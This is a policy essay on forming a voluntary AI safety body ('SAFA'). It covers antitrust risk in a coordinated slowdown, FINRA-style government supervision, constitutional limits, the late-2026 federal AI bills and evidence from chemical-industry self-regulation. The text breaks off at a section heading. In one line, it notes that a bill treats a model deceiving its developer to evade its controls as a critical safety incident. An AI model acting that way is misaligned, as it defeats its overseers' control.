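On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, publicly said they agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four in California, arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

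The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. A company's lawyers may now hesitate to let it ask for permission in public.

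The complaint's obvious weakness is that executives can praise the idea of slowing down without promising to do it, and courts require facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement. The plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. American law protects joint lobbying, so the founders can safely campaign together for a compulsory pause, though agreeing among themselves to pause would be legally risky.

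A suit like this could still be expensive. If 40 million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value for a year, their total loss would be $480 million, and trebled damages would be $1.44 billion. SAFA's founders therefore have to consider the risk of suits from their own customers as well as from the developers they punish.

### Are antitrust fears an obstacle or an excuse?

Lawyers have some reason to advise against cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a safety evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic jointly ran in 2025. It covered only models the companies had already released, possibly because of antitrust concerns. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but each company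 would also learn what its competitor was about to sell.

Security work may suffer too. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says American developers are failing to work together to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models' abilities. ProMarket, which covers competition policy, warns that even Project Glasswing, an alliance whose partners share sensitive security information, could violate Section 1.

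Others suspect that the companies want more than legal certainty. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse." In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout groups the request with the companies' attempts to block state laws and obtain a regulator of their own.

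OpenAI's conduct gives the skeptics some support. Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on common safety requirements, and the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

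Both sides of the antitrust debate are partly right, because they tend to have different activities in mind. Antitrust law is a poor excuse for failing to write a common test or report dangerous incidents, which trade bodies in other industries do routinely. Sharing unreleased models is harder to square with antitrust law, though outside testers could keep the results from competitors. Developers have good reason to fear antitrust liability if they agree to cut off a rival or slow development.

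### Permission from the antitrust agencies

The founders could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Such a review would suit SAFA's testing program, since the founders could describe who would see the results and how they would protect secrets. They should ask before they start, because the department reviews only proposed conduct.

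A favorable letter would not bind the FTC, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the subscribers in *Buist*. The department could also change its mind. Its letter would cover only the plan the founders had described, so a letter about testing would not apply to a later decision to cut off Birch.

General guidance would help more companies. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked the agencies to include clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of a group of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries have a long history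 of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought that guidance should not invite agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, a comparison that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. Guidance that followed this view could protect shared tests but not an agreed slowdown.

### The laws on standards and joint research

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 can spare a standards body treble damages and guarantees that its conduct is judged under the rule of reason. To qualify, the body needs open and balanced procedures, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The Act covers writing and interpreting voluntary standards and using them to assess products, so it might well cover a decision to withdraw a certificate. A fine or a cutoff is much harder to fit within the Act. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo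 (2025) describe standards as voluntary and say that companies adopt them mainly because of market forces. A standard would hardly be voluntary if SAFA enforced it by cutting off a developer's computing power.

The Act's definition of a standards organization expressly leaves out the companies that take part, so Alder and Cedar could still face treble damages.

Under an older part of the same legislation, companies that carry out research or testing together can notify the government of their joint venture. The participants themselves are then judged under the rule of reason and are liable only for single damages. The founders could use this protection for a shared laboratory, but it would not cover a slowdown because it generally excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research.

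### The Defense Production Act and new legislation

The Defense Production Act offers wider protection, which is why Thomas proposes using it before Congress acts. The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies after finding conditions that may directly threaten national defense. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Participants then have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims over what they do to carry out the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

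That agreement was meant to increase supply, and the Act refers to expanding productive capacity and supply as well as preparing for emergencies. Shared tests for biological and cyber threats could count as preparation. An agreement to develop fewer models would be harder to describe as preparation or as expanding supply. The defense would fail if the participants acted in order to violate antitrust law. It would also fail for acts outside the agreement's terms, so the agreement would have to provide for cutting off a developer's computing power if SAFA wanted to do that.

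The table compares the routes as they would apply to SAFA's members.

| Route | Protection from private suits | Could it cover a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | None | Only against a challenge by the Justice Department |
| 2004 standards law | None for members; single damages for the body | No |
| Notified research venture | Single damages | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defense for acts under the agreement | Doubtful |
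| New statute | Whatever Congress provides | Yes, if Congress says so |

A new statute could permit cooperation or require it. Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July with a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Senators also tried to attach an exemption to defense legislation, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An exemption for threat information would not let SAFA punish a developer or coordinate a slowdown.

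Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. SAFA would also no longer have to persuade the leading developer to give up its lead. But Congress could not exempt the companies from European law, and any voluntary steps beyond the statute would still carry antitrust risk.

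Neither kind of statute looked likely in the fall of 2026. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for the most powerful companies in history. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Defense Production Act route requires no new law, but it requires the support of the administration that criticized the companies' request.

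## What government backing adds

Birch can leave SAFA and keep selling its models, and only a law could stop it. A law could also protect SAFA from some of the lawsuits that would make it hesitate to punish anyone. The government would then have to supervise SAFA, because the US Constitution limits what a private body may do to companies that never agreed to its rules.

### What a law can give that a contract cannot

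Congress can make membership compulsory. Federal securities law bars most firms from trading for the public unless they belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to brokers in general. A similar law for AI would greatly increase what a developer has to lose. If the leading developer would gain $10 billion from an early release and had an even chance of being caught, losing a membership worth $500 million would not deter it. If expulsion also cost it an American business worth $25 billion, its expected loss from cheating would exceed $12.5 billion, so it would do better to comply. Compulsory membership would help less with a model that the developer used only internally, where a one in ten chance of detection would reduce the expected loss to about $2.5 billion.

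A law can also make the body's rules binding in their own right. SAFA could enforce its rules only as promises, and a court might refuse to enforce a fine it considered a penalty. Brokers have a legal duty to follow FINRA's rules, and the SEC can enforce those rules itself if FINRA does not.

But legal force does not make every fine collectible. FINRA's predecessor expelled the brokerage Fiero Brothers and fined it $1 million. The firm didn't pay, and in 2011 a federal appeals court held that Congress had given FINRA no power to sue for disciplinary fines. FINRA's fines therefore work mainly on firms that want to stay in the industry. SAFA could put an express right to sue for unpaid fines in its membership agreement, so on this one point a contract might serve it better than government backing.

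The third advantage is protection from antitrust suits. The New York Stock Exchange once required its members to charge fixed commissions, which would ordinarily be illegal price-fixing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply, because Congress had given the SEC direct power over commission rates and the SEC had used it. The exchange had lost the *Silver* case 12 years earlier, when no agency could review its decision to disconnect a dealer's telephone lines. Supervision explains much of the difference between the two outcomes, so a law that recognized SAFA without giving an agency real power over its decisions might protect it very little.

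Finally, American courts give a supervised SRO absolute immunity from damages for its regulatory acts, reasoning that it does work the SEC would otherwise have to do. In 1998 an appeals court dismissed a suit by Sparta Surgical, a company whose shares FINRA's predecessor had removed from its market on the first day of a public offering. The immunity applied even if the decision was made in bad faith. Immunity doesn't cover an SRO's ordinary business, so an investor who had bought shares in WorldCom, the telephone company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, could sue the same organization over advertisements promoting the stock.

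With this immunity, the body would owe Dogwood nothing for wrongly suspending its model. Dogwood could only appeal to the supervising agency and then to a court, and a successful appeal might return the model to the market without repaying the lost sales. The body could then act on an honest but uncertain test result without risking liability. It would also have less reason to be careful, so the quality of the agency's review would matter a great deal.

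### FINRA under the SEC

When FINRA wants a new rule, it files the text with the SEC and explains why the rule is needed. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open a longer proceeding. If the SEC uses every extension, its decision can take 240 days. Some filings, including many changes to members' fees, take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them.

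The full period would be long for AI. If the supervising agency published a new biological test on 1 March, it might not approve the test until 27 October, and a developer could release another model in the meantime. A faster timetable would be possible, but the agency would need staff who could judge new tests quickly.

The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules. Securities law allows it to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules, though Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses this power.

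A firm that loses its hearing and its appeal inside FINRA has 30 days to ask the SEC for review. The SEC decides for itself whether the firm did what FINRA found and whether that broke the rules. It can cancel or reduce the penalty but not increase it. A firm that loses again has 60 days to take the case to a federal appeals court. Under FINRA's rules, asking the SEC for review delays a fine but not an expulsion, so a firm can be out of business before any government official has considered its case.

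The SEC supervises FINRA's conduct as well as its rules. If FINRA fails to enforce the rules without a good excuse, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities or cancel its registration. SAFA's board would face no comparable consequence for ignoring a founder's breach.

### The power grid and the racetrack

NERC had voluntary standards for the power grid long before it had legal authority to enforce them. On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from the two governments found that companies had broken NERC's standards, but NERC could not fine them. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that made reliability standards mandatory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write and enforce them, and the first 83 became binding in June 2007.

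The law covers every user, owner and operator of the main grid, whether or not it has joined NERC. NERC must notify FERC of each penalty, and the penalty cannot take effect until at least 31 days later. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the standard itself. Thomas sees a gap here, because FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate.

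The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private nonprofit that Congress recognized in 2020 to regulate thoroughbred racing. Before that, rules on drugs and track safety varied widely between states. The Authority writes national rules, has horses tested for drugs, and can fine or suspend trainers. The Federal Trade Commission supervises it, and independent directors hold five of its nine board seats.

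| | FINRA | NERC | Horseracing authority | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | SEC | FERC | FTC | None |
| Who must obey | Most brokers | Users, owners and operators of the main grid | People who take part in covered races | Developers that sign |
| Government's power over rules | Approves and can rewrite | Approves, returns or orders a proposal | Approves and, since late 2022, can rewrite | None |
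| Government review of penalties | On appeal, often after an expulsion has taken effect | Possible before or after a penalty takes effect | On appeal, often after a suspension has begun | None |

The horseracing authority has had the most trouble in court. Its opponents sued before most of its program had started, and their lawsuits would be an obvious guide for anyone challenging an AI body.

### The constitutional limit

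The private nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that a private body may not use government power without government supervision. It doesn't restrict SAFA as planned, because SAFA's members would consent to its rules. The doctrine would apply as soon as Congress made other developers follow SAFA's rules.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down the labor provisions of a 1935 coal law. The law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set maximum hours for the whole industry. Similar majorities could set wages in each district. Every company owed a 15 percent tax on its coal, but those that joined the scheme got back nine-tenths of it. Justice George Sutherland called the labor provisions "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because they gave power over a company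 to private people whose interests might conflict with its own. Cohere could make a similar objection to a law that let SAFA's three founders write its rules.

Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission, which set the prices.

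The horseracing cases tested how much control the government needs. Under the original 2020 law, the FTC could reject a rule that was inconsistent with the statute but couldn't rewrite one because it disagreed with the policy. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held in November 2022 that this gave the FTC too little control. A month later, Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite rules, and the same court accepted the amended rulemaking system in 2024. But it held that the authority's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional, because the authority could investigate, charge and punish people before the FTC had any say. Two other appeals courts upheld the enforcement system, partly because the FTC could review the penalties and write rules controlling the authority's enforcement.

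In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider the horseracing cases in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided. That case involved a private company that helps run a federal telephone subsidy. The Court found no unlawful delegation, because the company advised the Federal Communications Commission and the commission made the decisions. That reasoning supports a private body that drafts rules more than one that punishes people. In August 2026, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) still counted the horseracing authority among the experiments facing constitutional objections.

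*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) dealt with expulsion, the penalty that matters most. A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine, a Utah brokerage, expelled and told it to cease and desist from certain practices. While Alpine's appeal was pending, FINRA accused it of violating the cease-and-desist order thousands of times and opened an expedited case to expel it at once. The federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A brokerage that had already lost its customers would gain little from winning an appeal.

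The ruling is narrower than FINRA's critics wanted. It came early in the lawsuit, it concerned expulsion rather than fines, and the court refused to halt the FINRA proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, and Frazier was still relying on the preliminary ruling in August 2026.

The lesson of *Alpine* for an AI body is to let the agency issue urgent orders. If the body's staff found that Birch had skipped the biological test, they could send the evidence to the agency, which could suspend the model within days while the body decided whether to expel Birch. Because the suspension would be the government's act, Birch could not challenge it by arguing that a private organization had shut it out of the market, though it could challenge the suspension on other grounds.

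### Who controls the supervisor

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom the law protected from dismissal without cause. She sued, and as Thomas describes it, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* means the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. These agencies include the SEC, FERC and the FTC.

A supervised AI body would therefore face political pressure through its supervisor. A president could replace officials who refused to change a safety test, whether to get a favored company's model approved or to tighten testing the president considered too lax. Thomas expects the supervisor to follow the party in power wherever Congress puts it, and would choose an agency for its expertise.

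He sees problems with each candidate. The SEC knows how to supervise an SRO but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to evaluate models for biological and cyber threats. A new agency might take years to set up, and the Energy Department has little experience as a regulator. He would build the supervisor from the parts of CAISI that test unreleased models and coordinate with other agencies. It would stay in the Commerce Department but be separate from NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate.

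Thomas relies on the body's private board for independence, since the president could not dismiss it. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so no president could replace them all in one term. The supervisor could veto a new governor.

The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a public-interest law firm that favors free markets, thinks this kind of independence is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires officers of the United States to be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department, in many cases with the Senate's approval. WLF's *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law and write regulations without any such appointment. It concludes that "the presidency can't be privatized." WLF made the same argument in a July 2026 court brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

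Courts have not accepted this argument against FINRA, and FINRA can reply that its officials work for a private corporation that the government did not create. In 2010 the Supreme Court distinguished the board that polices auditors from the securities SROs because the government had created the board and appointed its members. An AI body would thus be safer if developers founded it and the government recognized it later. Thomas's plan to name the first independent governors by statute would make the body look more like the auditors' board.

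*Slaughter* may still help WLF, because if the people who enforce federal law must answer to the president, it is harder to explain why FINRA's officials need not. Thomas values the private board for the same reason that WLF objects to it, so a court that agreed with WLF would remove the main protection in his design.

### Does supervision defeat the purpose?

The securities industry once had much more freedom to regulate itself. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, exchanges governed themselves and the SEC kept powers in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door." In 1938, the Maloney Act extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor.

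Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, describes how the SEC gradually took control of self-regulation in the securities industry. The exchanges did not always regulate as well as Congress had hoped, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review their decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly. The SEC also used informal pressure. FINRA still does most of the daily work, but the government increasingly decides how. Frazier accepts that some of this control was justified, since a self-regulatory organization can exclude a firm from its market.

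He thinks a loosely supervised AI body might exercise public power without being accountable to the public, which invites a constitutional challenge. But close supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Frazier proposes dividing the work among several private bodies. One would evaluate cyber risks under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another would evaluate biological risks under the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for testing. The private bodies could write tests and carry out audits, but a federal agency would have to compel evidence, impose sanctions or block a model itself, or promptly review a private body's decision to do so before it took effect.

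This is a sensible way to divide the powers, and it fits *Alpine* well. Assigning different subjects to different bodies is less convincing for general models. The same model can write malware and answer questions about viruses, so Birch would have to satisfy several bodies before each release. If two bodies competed over the same subject, Birch could look for the easier one. Frazier recognizes that problem and relies on CAISI's minimum standard to control it.

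Thomas's proposal, written two weeks earlier, had already tried to keep the supervising agency from taking over. The industry body would normally draft the rules. The agency could request a rule on a specific subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. It could edit the body's rules only on subjects that Congress had listed, would have to give reasons, and could be taken to court. The body would also have a legal duty to enforce its rules, and the agency could punish it for neglecting that duty or act against a developer directly.

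The threat of a government rule gives developers a reason to write a good one first. The threat works only if the agency could write a decent rule itself, which requires much of the expertise the industry body was meant to supply. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a regulator the same advantages, including higher pay and faster procedures. He doubts it would, because Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million a year. This obstacle is practical, and a serious enough scare might lead Congress to act differently.

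### Competitors as regulators

Supervision also matters when a state creates the regulator. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. Around 2006, the board began writing to people who whitened teeth in salons and shopping malls without a dental license. It sent at least 47 official letters ordering whiteners and others to stop, and it warned mall operators about renting space to whiteners. The whiteners, who charged less than dentists, left the market, and the FTC accused the board of breaking antitrust law.

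The board replied that antitrust law generally does not apply to acts of a state. The Supreme Court rejected this defense by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). It held that when a controlling number of a regulator's members compete in the market it regulates, the regulator is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not compete in that market, must have the power to veto or change the regulator's decisions, and must actually review their substance rather than merely be able to.

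Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, argued that a state agency remains a state agency however the state staffs it, and objected that the meaning of "controlling number" was unclear. FTC staff later advised that it could be less than a majority. If California set up an AI standards board that included the founders, an independent majority might therefore not make the board immune. A state official would need to examine each important decision. A federal body would rely on the securities cases instead, but there too the judges were concerned with whether anyone outside the industry had made the decision.

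An old objection to self-regulation holds that the regulated should not write the standards at all. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made this objection in November: "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cites social media as an industry that Congress left to regulate itself, with bad results.

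Industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, can happen without bribery or even bad faith. Suppose Alder's engineers draft a biological test. They will naturally choose questions they know how to grade, using equipment that Alder already has. Alder's next model may then pass in a week, while Birch needs two months to build the same equipment. The test might be good, but nobody at Alder has a strong reason to look for one that suits Birch better.

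In October, for example, *Politico* published a draft federal law that Anthropic, a developer with a reputation for caution, had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and arguably made it harder to block a dangerous model than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Companies are entitled to propose laws, and critics could attack this one because it leaked. A rule that SAFA's founders drafted in private committee might get much less scrutiny.

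Thomas would answer the objection by adding independent governors and requiring an agency to approve each rule. Both would help, but they usually see a draft rule after the industry's experts have decided what it should measure. Public comment and outside testers would help more if they came at the start.

There is also a dispute over whether the government needs industry for testing. OpenAI's June paper assumed that private assessors would do much of it. In a markup of OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, replied that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. But it warned that a requirement to pass CAISI's tests would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to run them. Both points seem right. The small number of developers makes public testing feasible, but it would still need funding for staff and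 computers.

### The bills of December 2026

By December, the leading bills in Congress had moved away from the FINRA model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. As the paper describes them, all three give the final decision to a public official rather than to a body like SAFA.

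The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which Jacobs, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, a distributor of press releases. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could stop a release. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others. Jacobs's office also promised civil penalties and emergency powers for serious and immediate dangers.

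The draft would also allow a compulsory slowdown, which largely avoids the antitrust risk of a voluntary one. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they put into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill would require a license for each advanced model before its release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. Outside testers, called independent verification organizations, would do much of the work that the SAFE AI Act gives to government staff.

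The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under that version, a new under secretary of commerce would license outside testers and write rules for companies' safety frameworks, with 180 days for each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The July bill also counted a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls as a critical safety incident. Trahan's revised version still relies on outside testers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December.

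| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in early December | Discussion draft | Announced by its sponsor | Revised bill |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main control | Federal safety standards and power to block release | License before release | Power to block dangerous models, without binding safety standards |
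| Known Republican sponsor | Maloy | None | None |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it would also be the slowest to take effect. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the president had signed the draft on the day of its release, most of it would not have applied until June 2028.

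According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force set a much earlier deadline, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Most of the developers had already promised to admit outside assessors in their September joint commitment. But a developer can meet the hiring deadline with a weak auditor. SAFA was supposed to set the qualifications for these auditors, but with less than four weeks left, it had not launched.

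### A voluntary body beside a public regulator

If one of these bills passed, the government would take over some of SAFA's planned work. An under secretary who licensed outside testers would decide which ones were qualified, even if SAFA disagreed. SAFA's certificate might also lose much of its value, because a bank that could ask for federal approval would have less reason to ask for SAFA's. Membership would then be less valuable, so losing it, the largest sanction SAFA could impose, would be a weaker deterrent.

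It would still be useful for SAFA to draft tests. A 1995 federal law requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, and CAISI could adopt a SAFA test after checking it. The test would then bind developers that had never joined SAFA, much as the boiler code in *Hydrolevel* became law in most states. CAISI should adopt a specific version and review each later one, because promising to accept whatever SAFA wrote next would give the founders a power that *Carter Coal* suggests they cannot have. SAFA's tests would also count as consensus standards only if its procedures were open.

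SAFA could also pass on urgent warnings. The July bill by Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks on threat information would also let developers coordinate their responses, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). One of its targets is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers. A joint body could collect reports of such attacks from all its members and warn them without revealing whose model was attacked.

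A public regulator could also make SAFA's penalties more effective. SAFA's hardest task is finding out that a member skipped a test. If its agreement treated a final government finding as proof of a breach, SAFA would not have to discover or prove the breach itself. In Birch's case, raising the chance of detection from 50 to 85 percent was enough to make the loss of a $500 million membership a deterrent. The agreement could also set stricter rules than the law, for instance for models below a federal threshold, and enforce them with bonds.

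Until a law takes effect, SAFA would be the main body regulating AI developers. The best reason to start it soon is that a new regulator could then improve on a test developers had already used for a year. But the founders could also use SAFA to argue that no law is needed. They could make that argument harder to defend by writing into SAFA's charter that it will hand its tests and results to a public regulator as soon as one exists.

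## What industry schemes achieved

Other industry bodies have started without a law behind them, as SAFA would, and some ran long enough for researchers to measure their effects. The best statistics come from the American chemical industry. Since 1987 its larger plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so economists can compare the emissions of companies that joined the industry's safety program with those of companies that stayed out.

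### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public came to distrust chemical companies in general. Their main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that every member had to adopt.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide how much and how. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that using less office paper could have met the requirement. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the council's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The council could expel a member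 that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's pollution with what they estimated for a plant of its size and line of business.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the program began, and they improved more slowly between 1990 and 1996. After the program started, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The whole industry's emissions fell by almost half over the period, so a member could have a good record and still be improving more slowly than non-members.

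Companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture, so this does not prove that joining made a company worse. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimate was still unfavorable to Responsible Care but no longer statistically significant. The test had limited data on such changes, since membership grew only from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox are more confident that the program failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

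A simple comparison could be biased in either direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in an early version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that Responsible Care will look less effective than it is if companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution, and more effective if they join because they were going to clean up anyway.

To avoid this problem, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if political pressure in New Jersey led Dow Chemical to join, its Louisiana plant would also belong to a member, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. Comparing many such plants with similar plants outside the program gives a better estimate of the effect of membership itself.

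Their final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar non-member plants. Plants on average cut their pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to almost four years of average reductions.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The method assumes that Dow's engineers in New Jersey do not share their improvements with colleagues in Louisiana, but in a well-run company they might. The early version, which used 2,735 plants, also gave a weaker result for pollution per employee, compatible with anything from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

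King and Lenox suggest that a safety program could make pollution worse because membership can work like insurance. A company that has signed the codes can tell a court or a journalist that it followed accepted practice, so it has less to fear from a poor record. SAFA's certificate could have the same effect if customers trusted it more than the tests behind it justified.

Responsible Care may have done more for the industry's reputation, which was one of its stated purposes. There is some evidence that after the program began, trouble at one member did less harm to other chemical companies.

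### What outside certification added

The council eventually tightened the program. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King describes this research, a federal report credited the research with a direct role in the reform. From 2005 the council required outside auditors to certify each member's management system. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. A 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, reports that the law already covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.

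Because the requirement started on a known date, researchers could compare the change in members' emissions with the change in non-members'. For example, if members' emissions fell by 20 percent after 2005 and non-members' fell by 15 percent, the estimated effect of certification would be the extra 5 percentage points. The method works only if both groups' emissions would have changed at the same rate without certification. A new regulation that mainly affected large plants would distort the result, because members tended to be larger.

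Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) applied this approach to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic tested whether certification affected the chance and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years, and the average effect was also statistically insignificant (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). These results cannot rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

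This is probably partly because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, and a company with a good system could still have modest goals. SAFA could easily make the same mistake if an auditor confirmed that Birch has a written procedure for biological tests without checking whether Birch ran the test on the model it released on 1 March.

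### Expulsion and who joins

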